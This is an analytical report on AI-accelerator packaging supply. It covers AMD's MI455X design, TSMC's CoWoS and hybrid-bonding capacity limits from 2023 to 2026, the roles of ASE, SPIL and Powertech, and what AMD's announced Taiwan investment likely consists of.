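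Real designs use several layers of silicon wiring because fast signals in neighbouring wires interfere with each other. Samsung's proposed interposer for HBM4E, the next version of the memory, has eight layers. Six carry signals, and grounded wiring between them provides shielding. Samsung expects that HBM4E could need twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E. The newer memory also needs additional power supply lines, which take space away from the signals.

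### The MI455X

AMD's 2026 accelerator uses both of TSMC's techniques. According to AMD's white paper on the chip, it has eight compute dies, two base dies, two I/O dies and 12 stacks of HBM4. TSMC makes the compute dies with its 2-nanometre process and the base dies with a 3-nanometre process. Four compute dies sit on each base die, almost certainly attached with SoIC-X, since AMD has kept the MI300's stacked design and names SoIC-X in its May statement.

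Each base die, which AMD calls a Fabric and Cache Die, contains half of the processor's 192 megabytes of shared cache and the controllers for six memory stacks. The two caches together can deliver 54 terabytes per second, more than twice the bandwidth of the memory. If all of this data crossed the hybrid bonds, moving it would take about 22 watts at 0.05 picojoules per bit. Moving it over a 2.5D link, at 0.2 to 0.3 picojoules per bit, would take 86 to 130 watts.

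Everything else in the package is side by side. CoWoS-L connects the two base dies to each other, to the I/O dies and to the memory. In the MI300, the base dies also handled off-package connections. AMD has moved those connections to the separate I/O dies, one at each end of the package.

| | MI300A | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked dies | 6 graphics, 3 CPU | 8 graphics | 8 graphics |
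| Base dies | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate I/O dies | None | None | 2 |
| Memory | 8 stacks of HBM3 | 8 stacks of HBM3E | 12 stacks of HBM4 |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Data wires to memory | 8,192 | 8,192 | 24,576 |
| Layer beneath the chips | Silicon interposer | Silicon interposer (CoWoS-S) | Organic interposer with bridges (CoWoS-L) |

The MI455X has three times as many data wires to memory as the MI355X and six times as many as Fiji had in 2015. Each wire is slightly slower than in the MI355X, at about 7.6 gigabits per second instead of 8, so the whole increase in bandwidth, from 8 to 23.3 terabytes per second, comes from the added wires. Nvidia's Rubin processor instead uses eight HBM4 stacks running at about 10.7 gigabits per second per wire, according to ServeTheHome. Rubin reaches nearly the same bandwidth, 22 terabytes per second, with a third fewer wires. AMD's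 design lets the memory chips run at a lower speed per wire and provides more capacity, but it makes the packaging harder.

The four additional memory stacks help explain the change from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L. CoWoS-S would have needed an even larger silicon interposer to fit them, whereas CoWoS-L needs silicon only for its bridges. AMD has not published the pitch of the connections, so it is unclear whether the MI455X has lower wiring density than its predecessor.

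CoWoS-L may be new to AMD, but it closely resembles EFB. In both methods, the processors and memory go on last. ServeTheHome calls the move to CoWoS-L a big change after 12 years of CoWoS-S, but Fiji and the MI200 did not use CoWoS.

### What ASE and SPIL can do

ASE and SPIL have both attached HBM for AMD before, in Fiji and the MI200, but there is no good evidence that either company offered hybrid bonding in volume by late 2026.

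ASE is working on hybrid bonding. Cao (2025), in *Empowering AI through Advanced Packaging for Chiplet and Heterogeneous Integration*, names 3D hybrid bonding among the key technologies for AI processors, but does not claim that ASE was producing it. ASEH's *Innovation Service*, the group's account of its research in 2025, lists work on flip chip, wire bonding and packages that combine several components, but does not mention hybrid bonding. At the ECTC packaging conference in 2026, ASE and Mitsui Chemicals presented a research demonstration of copper pads bonded at 200 °C with a pitch of 10 micrometres, using a polymer instead of oxide. The polymer is soft enough to give way around small particles, which would suit a packaging company.

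In September 2026, an industry alliance started by TSMC and ASE held a conference on 3D chips that focused on readiness for mass production, according to TrendForce's *2026 3D IC Outlook* (2026). ASE may well enter the field, but its role in the alliance doesn't show that it is close to running a production line.

Dust is a large part of the difficulty. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2024 that hybrid bonding generally requires a class 1 cleanroom or better, while TechSearch International (2025) gives class 100 as the minimum. The class is the maximum number of particles half a micrometre or larger allowed per cubic foot of air. TSMC can reuse older chip factories, which are already very clean. SemiAnalysis expected most OSATs to need new cleanrooms, as well as polishing and deposition machines they had little experience running. Fan-out packaging has since given ASE and SPIL more practice with some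 of these processes, though at dimensions measured in micrometres.

ASE and SPIL do more of the work in CoWoS. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026), they and Amkor have mounted finished modules on substrates for years under licence from TSMC. The earlier chip-on-wafer stage stayed mostly at TSMC.

That began to change in 2024. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ, reported that TSMC would give SPIL its first chip-on-wafer orders. SPIL planned to install the machines at a plant in Taichung in the second quarter of 2025 and increase production in the third. ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said the company had been developing both stages with its foundry partners for many years. The initial scale was probably modest, since Li, in *TSMC's go-to partner for AI demand*, put SPIL's investment at only US$13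 million.

In August 2026, several outlets reported a much larger transfer. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* says that TSMC began outsourcing chip-on-wafer work that month and had previously outsourced only the mounting on substrates. TrendForce says that TSMC was expanding a small existing arrangement, which fits better with the orders to SPIL two years earlier. TSMC outsourced the work because it was short of CoWoS capacity.

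TSMC uses the term "chip-on-wafer" for two different processes. In CoWoS it means soldering chips to an interposer, which is the work TSMC is passing to the OSATs, while in SoIC it means hybrid bonding one chip to another. A report that ASE or SPIL is taking on "chip-on-wafer" work is therefore not evidence that the company can do hybrid bonding.

The Taiwanese outlet Mirror Daily, as cited by TrendForce, reported in June 2026 that ASE and SPIL were building their own chip-on-wafer lines with backing from customers such as AMD. Chip designers would have TSMC make the wafers and send them straight to ASE or SPIL for the whole CoWoS-type process, including memory attachment. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not specify which products would use the lines. An accelerator like the MI455X could not go straight from the wafer factory to ASE or SPIL, because TSMC would have to attach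 its compute dies to their base dies on its hybrid bonding line before anyone could place them on an interposer.

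## 2023 to spring 2026: why packaging limited the supply of AI chips

TSMC gave some CoWoS work to other companies because its own lines could not keep up with demand for AI accelerators. From 2023 until early 2025, packaging probably limited the number of accelerators more than any other input. High-bandwidth memory then became the tighter limit, and by the spring of 2026 TSMC was short of wafers as well.

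### The scarcest input sets the output

An accelerator needs processor dies, memory stacks, space on a packaging line and a substrate, and a shortage of any one limits output even when the others are plentiful. The table shows invented monthly supplies for a company whose accelerator has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. Each logic wafer yields 50 good dies, and each packaging wafer has room for 16 accelerators.

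| Input | Monthly supply | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 6,000 | 150,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1,040,000 | 130,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 6,000 | 96,000 |
| Substrates | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The company can start 96,000 accelerators a month. If 95 percent of the packages work, it produces 91,200 working ones. Its monthly output is y × min(50L/2, H/8, 16P, S), where y is the packaging yield and L, H, P and S are the monthly supplies of logic wafers, HBM stacks, packaging wafers and substrates.

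Doubling the packaging supply to 12,000 wafers raises output by only 35 percent, to 123,500 accelerators. The line can now package 192,000, but there is only enough memory for 130,000, so about a third of the line stands idle until the company gets more memory.

Each chip designer has its own contracts, so one company can be short of packaging while another is short of memory. Some supplies are also easier to increase than others. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch therefore considers logic a softer limit. Accelerator designers could get more wafers by outbidding companies that make chips for phones and PCs. CoWoS and HBM go almost entirely to AI, so designers could get little extra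 supply by outbidding buyers in other industries.

### Larger packages use up capacity faster

Packaging companies count their capacity in wafers per month, and the number of accelerators on each wafer depends on the size of the interposer. Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the area of a single exposure, so an interposer of 3.3 reticles covers 2,831 square millimetres and one of 5.5 reticles covers 4,719. If both are square, their sides are 53.2 and 68.7 millimetres long.

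A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 25 of the smaller interposers or 15 of the larger ones, but far fewer fit. The wafer is round and the saw cuts in straight lines, so the interposers have to lie on a grid. The outermost 3 millimetres are also unusable, so every corner must be within 147 millimetres of the centre.

Sixteen of the smaller interposers fit on a wafer, in rows of three, five, five and three, with the farthest corners 143 millimetres from the centre. Nine of the larger ones fit in a three-by-three square, with corners 146 millimetres from the centre, and that grid has no room for a tenth. The table applies a 95 percent yield to a line that processes 10,000 wafers a month.

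| | 3.3 reticles | 5.5 reticles |
|---|---|---|
| Interposers per wafer | 16 | 9 |
| Packages started per month | 160,000 | 90,000 |
| Good packages per month | 152,000 | 85,500 |
| Wafers needed for 152,000 good packages | 10,000 | 17,800 |

An interposer that is 67 percent larger therefore cuts the number of packages by 44 percent. The larger package may also have a lower yield, since it holds more parts that can fail. At a 90 percent yield, the line would produce 81,000 of the larger packages. Rectangular interposers give somewhat different counts, but the area wasted at the wafer's edge grows with interposer size in much the same way.

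Larger interposers reduce the number of packages per wafer by more than they reduce the computing power. Nine interposers of 5.5 reticles have a combined area of 49.5 reticles, 6 percent less than the 52.8 of the 16 smaller ones. If designers fill the added area with processors and memory, each wafer carries nearly as much silicon as before. Counting only accelerators can therefore make a packaging line seem less productive than it is, and two companies' accelerator sales are a poor measure of how much packaging each used.

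### What a failed package costs

A package that fails usually contains good processors and memory that nobody can remove and reuse. The packaging is a small part of the loss. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, or about $1,060 for each of 16 packages. The 288 gigabytes of HBM3E in Nvidia's B300 accelerator would cost $3,500 to $4,300, even at the $12 to $15 per gigabyte that Epoch uses for an older generation of HBM.

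Epoch estimates that the four big designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS in 2025, $7 billion on logic dies and $31.5 billion on HBM. On average, each dollar of packaging went with $4.60 of dies and memory. A cheaper packaging line can therefore cost more overall if it ruins more packages. By these averages, a line with a 90 percent yield would have to charge about 30 percent less than one with a 95 percent yield to produce working accelerators at the same cost.

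Failures also use up inputs that may themselves be scarce. To make a million good accelerators at a yield of 95 percent, a company has to start about 1,053,000. If each has eight memory stacks, the failures use up about 421,000 stacks. At a yield of 99 percent, they use up about 81,000.

Epoch assumes yields of 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S. Yields for CoWoS-L were lower at first, when Nvidia adopted it for Blackwell, the generation of accelerators after Hopper. Epoch reports that a change to the masks, the templates for the circuit patterns, had solved the problem by late 2024, but still assumes a lower yield for CoWoS-L. TSMC does not publish its packaging yields, so these figures are outside estimates.

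### Why new lines take so long

TSMC ran out of space in some of the clean rooms it needed for fine wiring. Its factory at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, had long been a centre for CoWoS, but TrendForce reported that most of the expansion went to Zhunan, further south, because Longtan lacked room. At Taichung, TSMC first added capacity for mounting modules on substrates and left the chip-on-wafer stage until the following year. So a new building at one site did not add complete packages until another site could supply the modules.

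The line also needs machines for coating, plating, grinding, bonding and testing, and a shortage of one type can hold up the whole line. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* counted 28 suppliers upstream of CoWoS and HBM and described TSMC's rush orders to fill the Zhunan factory. In October 2024 TrendForce, citing MoneyDJ, reported that equipment makers had almost no delivery slots left for 2025 and that TSMC had already ordered machines for 2026.

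After installing the machines, the packaging company has to tune them until the yield is acceptable. The customer also has to qualify the plant, which usually takes up to several weeks at ASE and SPIL. Qualifying a new package design takes longer, because a single reliability test, such as SPIL's 1,000 hours of storage, lasts six weeks. Epoch assumes that an accelerator enters packaging about eight weeks before it is sold, so even a finished line would take about two months to affect supply.

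A new wafer factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A packaging plant can be ready sooner, especially in an existing building. TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux in 2024, and Chen and Shen, in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*, linked the purchase to a large increase in packaging capacity the next year. But TrendForce, in *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024), expected only small-scale production there by the end of 2025. The existing building saved construction time, but TSMC still needed more than a year to equip it and start production.

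The quickest option is to convert an existing line. At the opening of a SPIL plant in Taichung in January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described plans to switch capacity from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L (Reuters, *Nvidia CEO says its advanced packaging technology needs are changing*, 2025). Conversion changes which accelerators a line can package but adds little or no total capacity.

### 2023 and 2024: TSMC runs short of CoWoS

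In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company had no difficulty supplying wafers for accelerators but could not meet all the demand for CoWoS packaging (TSMC, 2023). He expected some relief towards the end of 2024, and TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity that year.

In September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the problem was "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity", not a shortage of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports that demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled. TSMC could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs, and Liu thought the shortage would ease in a year and a half.

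These statements are unusually good evidence because TSMC makes both the wafers and the packages, so it could see that it had enough wafers but too little packaging capacity. It also had no obvious reason to blame its own packaging lines if something else was delaying its customers.

The shortage outlasted the first expansion. In April 2024, TSMC (2024) expected to more than double its CoWoS capacity that year and was using OSATs to add more, but Wei said the total would still be too small. A month later, AnandTech reported that TSMC had announced plans to increase capacity by more than 60 percent a year until at least 2026. At 60 percent a year, capacity would reach 4.1 times its 2023 level in 2026. By October, TSMC expected capacity to double in both 2024 and 2025, which would bring it to four times the 2023 level a year earlier, but demand was still well ahead of supply.

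TSMC gives only multiples like these. The usual figures for wafers per month come from analysts and the trade press. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* gives one widely used set, which Epoch treats as year-end levels.

| Year | Analysts' estimates, wafers per month | TSMC's statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Too little to meet demand |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | At least double 2023 |
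| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 (forecast) | Double 2024 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 (forecast) | More than four times 2023 |

Measured by the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6 times in 2024 and 1.9 times in 2025, slightly more over the two years than TSMC's statements imply. Huang similarly estimated in January 2025 that the amount of advanced packaging was "probably four times" what it had been less than two years before, according to Taipei Times (2025).

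Other forecasts differed widely. For 2025, Chen and Shen's sources expected 60,000 wafers a month, while MoneyDJ's expected 80,000. Forecasts for 2026 ranged from 70,000 to 120,000, and by June 2026 TrendForce was reporting an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000. Capacity was clearly growing, but the estimates vary too much to support a claim that depends on a difference of 10,000 wafers a month.

Growth in wafers also overstates growth in packages if interposers get larger. At the midpoints, TSMC could process 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 a year later. If each wafer held 16 interposers in 2024 and nine in 2025, the number of packages started would have risen only from 600,000 a month to 630,000. The real increase was greater because customers did not all change interposer sizes at once, but the calculation shows how TSMC could nearly double its wafer capacity and still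 have customers waiting.

### How customers divided the capacity

Nvidia took more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. At the start of 2025, SemiMedia (2025) reported a forecast that Nvidia would account for 63 percent of that year's demand. Broadcom, which helps Google develop its accelerators, would account for 13 percent, and AMD and Marvell for 8 percent each. Epoch later estimated similar shares for 2025, with 58.5 percent for Nvidia, about 13 percent for Google and 8.6 percent for AMD.

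Nvidia had an even stronger hold on the newer CoWoS-L. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Reserves 70% of 2025 CoWoS-L Capacity for NVIDIA* cites a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News that Nvidia had secured more than 70 percent of TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity for 2025. *Jensen Huang visits SPIL's new Taiwan factory, boosting AI chip production capabilities* reports that SPIL's chairman, C. W. Tsai, said the Taichung plant Huang had come to open was meant to meet Nvidia's demand. AMD therefore shares SPIL's space and engineers with Nvidia.

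TSMC has not published a rule for dividing its capacity. When an analyst asked in April 2024 whether it would reserve a share for smaller customers, Wei said he wanted all of them to succeed. He added that production was easier to increase with long-term partners, because they already worked well with TSMC on complex processes. That would tend to favour companies with large and established orders, even without a policy of preferring them.

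Epoch's estimates imply that AMD's share of CoWoS wafers fell from about 14 percent in 2024 to 8.6 percent in 2025, even as capacity grew. AMD's use rose 12 percent, from about 49,000 wafers to 55,000, while Nvidia's doubled from 187,000 to 377,000. JP Morgan's estimates for AMD, 45,000 and 52,000 wafers, show similar growth.

The evidence for 2025 suggests that AMD was held back at least partly by weak sales, and not only by Nvidia crowding it out. Epoch notes that AMD's MI325X accelerator sold less well than expected and that American export controls disrupted sales of the MI308X, a version for China. AMD's stock of finished products grew from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion during the year, and AMD attributed the growth in its inventory mainly to the ramp of its data centre products. The stock includes server processors and other chips, so the number of unsold accelerators is unknown.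 Still, a company with a severe shortage of packaging would not normally build up finished goods so quickly.

The MI355X, AMD's main accelerator in late 2025, uses CoWoS-S, which was easier to get than CoWoS-L. Epoch cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained scarce. AMD moved to CoWoS-L for the MI455X, which put it in more direct competition with Nvidia for the same packaging lines.

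### 2025 to spring 2026: the limit moves

Epoch tried to date the change by comparing how much of each input the four big designers used with how much the world produced. It estimated their use from accelerator sales, adding unsold stock and allowing for the weeks between packaging and sale. The results suggest the designers used 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. The share then fell to 83 percent in the second quarter and stayed between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of the year.

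The timing matches Liu's September 2023 forecast almost exactly, while Wei's forecast from July 2023 was slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI was less confident in its estimate for the first quarter of 2025 than in its yearly totals, because small changes in its assumptions would push demand above supply. An earlier Epoch analysis attributed more than 90 percent of both CoWoS and HBM for all of 2025 to the designers. The later version lowered the CoWoS figure to about 87 percent, partly because it treated inventory in more detail.

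By contrast, the same four companies used a growing share of the world's HBM: 64 to 68 percent by value in 2024, 92 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 97 percent in the fourth. New American export controls had cut off most HBM sales to China at the end of 2024, which freed some supply, but the newer accelerators needed far more memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in Nvidia's earlier H200. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025, and Epoch puts AMD's 2025 share at 7 percent.

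A high share alone does not prove a shortage, because a market can have one dominant group of buyers and still produce enough for them. But SK Hynix and Micron had also sold all the HBM they could make in 2025, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch's four designers used 84 percent of CoWoS capacity, and the other 16 percent was not all idle. Other designers used some of it, and part of the rest may have been CoWoS-S, which could not replace CoWoS-L without a conversion.

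Asked about CoWoS in October 2025, Wei said that both wafer production and packaging for AI were very tight, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). In 2023, he had reported no trouble with wafers. He declined to give a figure for CoWoS capacity in 2026.

By January 2026 some buyers considered wafers the main limit. According to Dolphin Research's summary of that month's investor call, Wei said a company that buys from TSMC's customers had told him to solve the bottleneck in TSMC's wafers before worrying about electricity or other parts of a data centre.

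In April a JPMorgan analyst, Gokul Hariharan, told Wei that all of TSMC's customers seemed to describe wafers as their biggest constraint. Wei expected supply to remain very tight and pointed to three new factories for the 3-nanometre process, the first of which would start volume production in 2027. Later in the call TSMC described its packaging capacity as "very tight also" and said it had to work with OSATs to increase it. In June investors still estimated the CoWoS shortfall at about 20 percent.

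Accelerator designers had moved to the 3-nanometre process, where they competed with phone makers for capacity that TSMC could not expand quickly. In May 2026 Epoch wrote that the supply of logic chips was likely to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin adopted that process. It also expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

In April, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked whether TSMC would let competitors package the processor dies it makes, since some customers were considering Intel's EMIB for very large packages. Wei said that other companies' packaging gave customers more choice and allowed TSMC to do more business with them. Another company's packaging line lets TSMC sell wafers that would otherwise be delayed when packaging is the scarcest input. If wafers or memory are scarcer, the line can help one chip designer use its share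 of them sooner or at lower cost, but it cannot raise the industry's total output.

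## May 2026: what AMD announced with ASE and SPIL

AMD announced its plans with ASE and SPIL on 21 May 2026, when TSMC was short of both wafers and packaging capacity. The press release describes work with ASE and SPIL on bridges built on wafers, and with Powertech Technology (PTI), another Taiwanese packaging company, on bridges built on large rectangular panels. Most of the rest is about Helios, AMD's rack of AI accelerators, and the companies that help build it.

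### The wording of the release

AMD wrote that it was working with ASE, SPIL and other partners to "develop and qualify next-generation wafer-based 2.5D bridge interconnect technology." Qualification comes before volume production, so this work was still unfinished in May. SPIL had already made EFB packages in volume for the MI200, so "next-generation" must refer to a newer version. AMD did not explain how the two versions differ. Larger modules and bridges with through-silicon vias are likely candidates, since SPIL's engineers had published work on both.

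The release does not specify quantities, dates or plants for ASE and SPIL. AMD also lists its Taiwan plans among its forward-looking statements, which are expectations that a company warns may not come true. The announcement is therefore a statement of intent, and any binding terms would be in contracts that AMD has not published.

AMD wrote that EFB supports Venice, and on the same day it said that Venice production was ramping up at TSMC. Production may have started before the package was ready, since a wafer spends months in the factory before anyone can package its chips, and ASE and SPIL could have finished their qualification in that time. AMD may also have approved one version of EFB for the first processors while it worked on another version or on additional plants. The release is compatible with both explanations.

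AMD says EFB increases the bandwidth between chips and improves power efficiency, but the release gives no figures and doesn't specify what package AMD compared it with. The comparison is probably with ordinary substrate wiring, which AMD's fourth-generation EPYC processors used. AMD's 2024 figures show that EFB saves little energy compared with a silicon interposer.

Steven Tsai, a sales executive at ASE, called the work a significant step in scaling advanced packaging for high-volume products, and said the companies were working to "industrialize EFB." His wording fits EFB's history, since AMD had needed tens of thousands of EFB packages for the Frontier supercomputer and a mainstream server processor sells in far larger numbers. John Yu, a sales executive at SPIL, said that techniques like EFB were taking advanced packaging "into new applications." A server processor would be a new application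 for EFB, which AMD had used in accelerators. Neither executive gave a capacity, a date or a sum of money.

### Where memory and hybrid bonding come in

AMD mentions high-bandwidth memory and 3D hybrid bonding in a single sentence, which lists them with chiplet designs and rack-scale systems as established strengths that the new work builds on. It does not assign memory attachment or hybrid bonding to ASE or SPIL. TSMC does both for AMD's current accelerators, but AMD does not mention TSMC in this release because it covered that work in its separate statement.

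The part about Helios makes the three techniques easy to confuse. Right after describing the bridge packages, AMD wrote that it and its partners were "applying these innovations" to support the rack. A Helios rack contains both Venice processors, which AMD ties to EFB, and accelerators, which need hybrid bonding and HBM. EFB is in the rack as part of the Venice package. The release calls the accelerator MI450X, but AMD launched the MI455X in July.

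Early press reports were less precise than the release. In the Reuters report *AMD plans to invest over $10 billion across Taiwan’s AI sector*, Palyekar (2026) described the work with ASE and SPIL as developing "more power-efficient technology for AI systems and processors" and wrote that AMD wanted more capacity to build and assemble advanced AI chips. The report mentions neither HBM nor hybrid bonding, but a reader could easily conclude that ASE and SPIL were going to package AMD's accelerators.

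DIGITIMES's *AMD deepens Taiwan supply chain ties with US$10B-plus push* (2026) covers both of AMD's statements together. It correctly links SoIC-X and CoWoS-L to TSMC, but puts them under the same $10 billion headline as ASE and SPIL. Neither outlet claimed that ASE or SPIL would do the hybrid bonding or attach the memory. The confusion arises when a shorter account describes the contents of such an article as a single "advanced packaging" project.

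### What the $10 billion might consist of

AMD gave one figure, more than $10 billion, for its investments across Taiwan. The release names 11 companies: three that package chips, three that make substrates and five that build servers, racks or their parts. It does not break down the total by company or specify the form of the investment.

In Taipei the next day, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that AMD and its partners were investing together so that capacity would be available to support revenue from late 2026 through 2029. *AMD to promote packaging ecosystem* (Wang, 2026) reports that AMD said it was investing to secure advanced packaging capacity over the next three years. It is unclear whether the $10 billion includes the partners' own spending.

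The $10 billion would be about $2.9 billion a year if spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2029. The ASE group's assembly and test business had revenue of about $12 billion in 2025 from all its customers. The sum is large even for a company of that size, but ASE and SPIL will get only part of it.

AMD's "investment" could mean paying in advance, signing orders it cannot cancel, buying machines for a supplier's factory, or taking a stake in a supplier. A prepayment gives the supplier cash to build with. An order only promises future revenue, which may help the supplier borrow, but the supplier must still pay for the new line first. Orders also include money AMD would have spent on packaging anyway, so $10 billion of orders would add much less than $10 billion of new factories and machines.

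AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 27 June contains the first accounts after the announcement. The accounts and their notes have no separate entry for the Taiwan plan and do not name any packaging supplier. Several entries could include some of the money, or might appear to.

| Entry in the accounts | Amount | AMD's description |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional commitments | $30.3 billion | Mainly wafers, substrates, components, cloud computing, software and licences |
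| Increase in prepaid expenses and other assets, first half | $1.0 billion | Mainly prepayments under supply agreements |
| Purchases of property and equipment, first half | $1.2 billion | Not tied to Taiwan |
| Lease guarantees | $4.1 billion | Data centre leases of commercial partners |
| Investment commitments made after 27 June | Up to $5.0 billion | Conditional, through fiscal 2028, recipient unnamed |

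The commitments are orders and contracts that AMD would pay heavily to cancel. About $17.4 billion of the total falls due in the rest of 2026, and $10.9 billion from 2027 through 2029. The $10.9 billion also includes cloud computing contracts and licences, so firm orders for most of a $10 billion packaging plan in those three years would leave almost nothing for anything else. Much of the plan was therefore probably not under firm contract in June, unless AMD intended to spend most of the money in 2026.

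The commitments also grew more before the announcement than after it. OpenCapital (2026), a financial data site, puts them at $25.7 billion at the end of March, up about $13.5 billion from three months earlier. They rose by another $4.6 billion in the second quarter. AMD's new orders exceeded these increases, because the balance falls whenever a supplier delivers. It is still possible that AMD counted some earlier orders in the sum it announced in May.

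Prepayments fit Su's description best, since they help a supplier build capacity before it has anything to sell. AMD's prepaid expenses and other assets rose by $1.0 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $0.4 billion a year earlier. But AMD's supply agreements may also cover wafers and memory, and some of these payments must date from before May. Even if the whole increase went to packaging companies, it would be about a tenth of the announced sum.

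AMD has also been buying more equipment. SiliconANGLE's *AMD more than doubles its data center revenue, but its stock falls* (2026) reports capital spending of $808 million in the second quarter, up from $282 million a year earlier. Chip designers sometimes own machines in a supplier's plant, particularly testers, so part of this spending could be for packaging. Andrew Rocco, an analyst at Zacks Investment Research, linked the increase to new products and the need to secure memory, but did not mention packaging.

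AMD owns parts of some packaging companies and valued its stakes at $302 million. In the first half of the year, it bought $1.2 billion of services from these companies, mostly assembly, testing and packaging. AMD stated that it had no obligation to fund them. The companies cannot include ASE or SPIL, which their holding company owns entirely.

The two largest remaining entries probably have nothing to do with packaging. The $4.1 billion of guarantees would require AMD to pay if certain partners defaulted on their data centre leases. AMD disclosed the later commitment of up to $5 billion directly after its holdings in private companies, so it is probably for more such stakes. Adding these amounts to the orders and prepayments would make the Taiwan plan seem much better documented than it is.

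The investment is most likely a mix of long-term orders and prepayments, perhaps with some equipment. On AMD's August call with analysts, Su said the company had been working with suppliers to increase its supply of wafers, "back-end capacity" (packaging and testing) and substrates for server processors, according to StatementDog's transcript, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). She expected much more capacity in 2027 but did not say how much AMD was spending on packaging.

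AMD's free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and equipment purchases, then fell from $1.5 billion to $0.6 billion in the third quarter. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)* reports that adjusted operating profit rose 75 percent in the same period. Larger prepayments and building up stock for the launch of Helios would both reduce free cash flow, and these figures alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

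### Panels with Powertech

AMD's work with Powertech uses the same kind of bridge package but makes many more packages at once. In panel-level packaging, manufacturers build the bridge layer and redistribution layers on a large rectangular panel instead of a round wafer. AMD and Powertech did not give the panel's size in the announcement. A common size is 510 by 515 millimetres, 3.7 times the area of a 300-millimetre wafer.

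The number of packages increases by more than that because rectangular modules fit a rectangular panel better. The table uses the square modules from the earlier calculation, which have areas of 3.3 and 5.5 reticles.

| | 300 mm wafer | 510 × 515 mm panel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total area, mm² | 70,700 | 262,650 | 3.7 |
| Modules of 3.3 reticles | 16 | 81 | 5.1 |
| Modules of 5.5 reticles | 9 | 49 | 5.4 |
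| Area used by the larger modules | 60% | 88% | 1.5 |

The larger modules are 68.7 millimetres wide, so seven in a row take up 481 millimetres and leave about 14 millimetres on each side for handling and alignment marks. A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month could start 90,000 of these modules, while a panel line would need only about 1,840 panels a month to start as many. The advantage of panels grows with module size.

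The saving depends on the cost of processing a panel. If a panel cost four times as much to process as a wafer, packaging each of the larger modules would cost 27 percent less. By Epoch AI's averages for accelerators, that saving is less than 5 percent of the combined cost of packaging, dies and memory. A fall in yield from 95 to 90.5 percent would cancel it. Packages without HBM contain cheaper parts, so the yield of a panel line for them could fall further before cancelling the saving.

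Panels risk a lower yield because they are harder to keep flat than wafers. When a sheet bends evenly, its height above the centre grows with the square of the distance from the centre. A curve that lifts the edge of a wafer by 1 millimetre would lift the corners of a 510 by 515 millimetre panel by 5.8 millimetres. The machines have to hold the panel flat for lithography and attaching chips.

Alignment errors also grow with distance. If the resin shrinks by 0.01 percent more than expected, the outermost corner of a large module on a wafer, 146 millimetres from the wafer's centre, would move by about 15 micrometres. On the panel, the outermost corner is 340 millimetres from the centre and would move by 34 micrometres, nearly the 35 to 45 micrometres between neighbouring pads in AMD's EFB packages. Lithography machines can measure the distortion and correct for it one area at a time, but that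 slows production. Die shift in the bridges adds to these errors.

Panel lines also need different equipment. Wafer factories often spread liquid coatings by spinning the wafer, which does not work well on a large rectangle. Panel sizes vary between companies, so equipment makers cannot sell one standard machine. If a machine breaks a panel after the chips are on, the company loses 49 large modules, compared with nine on a wafer.

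AMD announced in May that it and Powertech had qualified the industry's first panel-based 2.5D version of EFB, but DIGITIMES wrote that the companies were still validating it. AMD described the "interconnect" as qualified, which means the wiring between the chips rather than a finished product or a production line. Powertech had told investors in late April that it was still speeding up sample verification and planned volume production in 2027, according to udn's *AMD點名台封測廠 扇出型先進封裝搶AI商機*, published the day of the announcement. Powertech's wiring method had therefore probably passed AMD's tests, while the company probably still had to get products approved and equip a volume production line.

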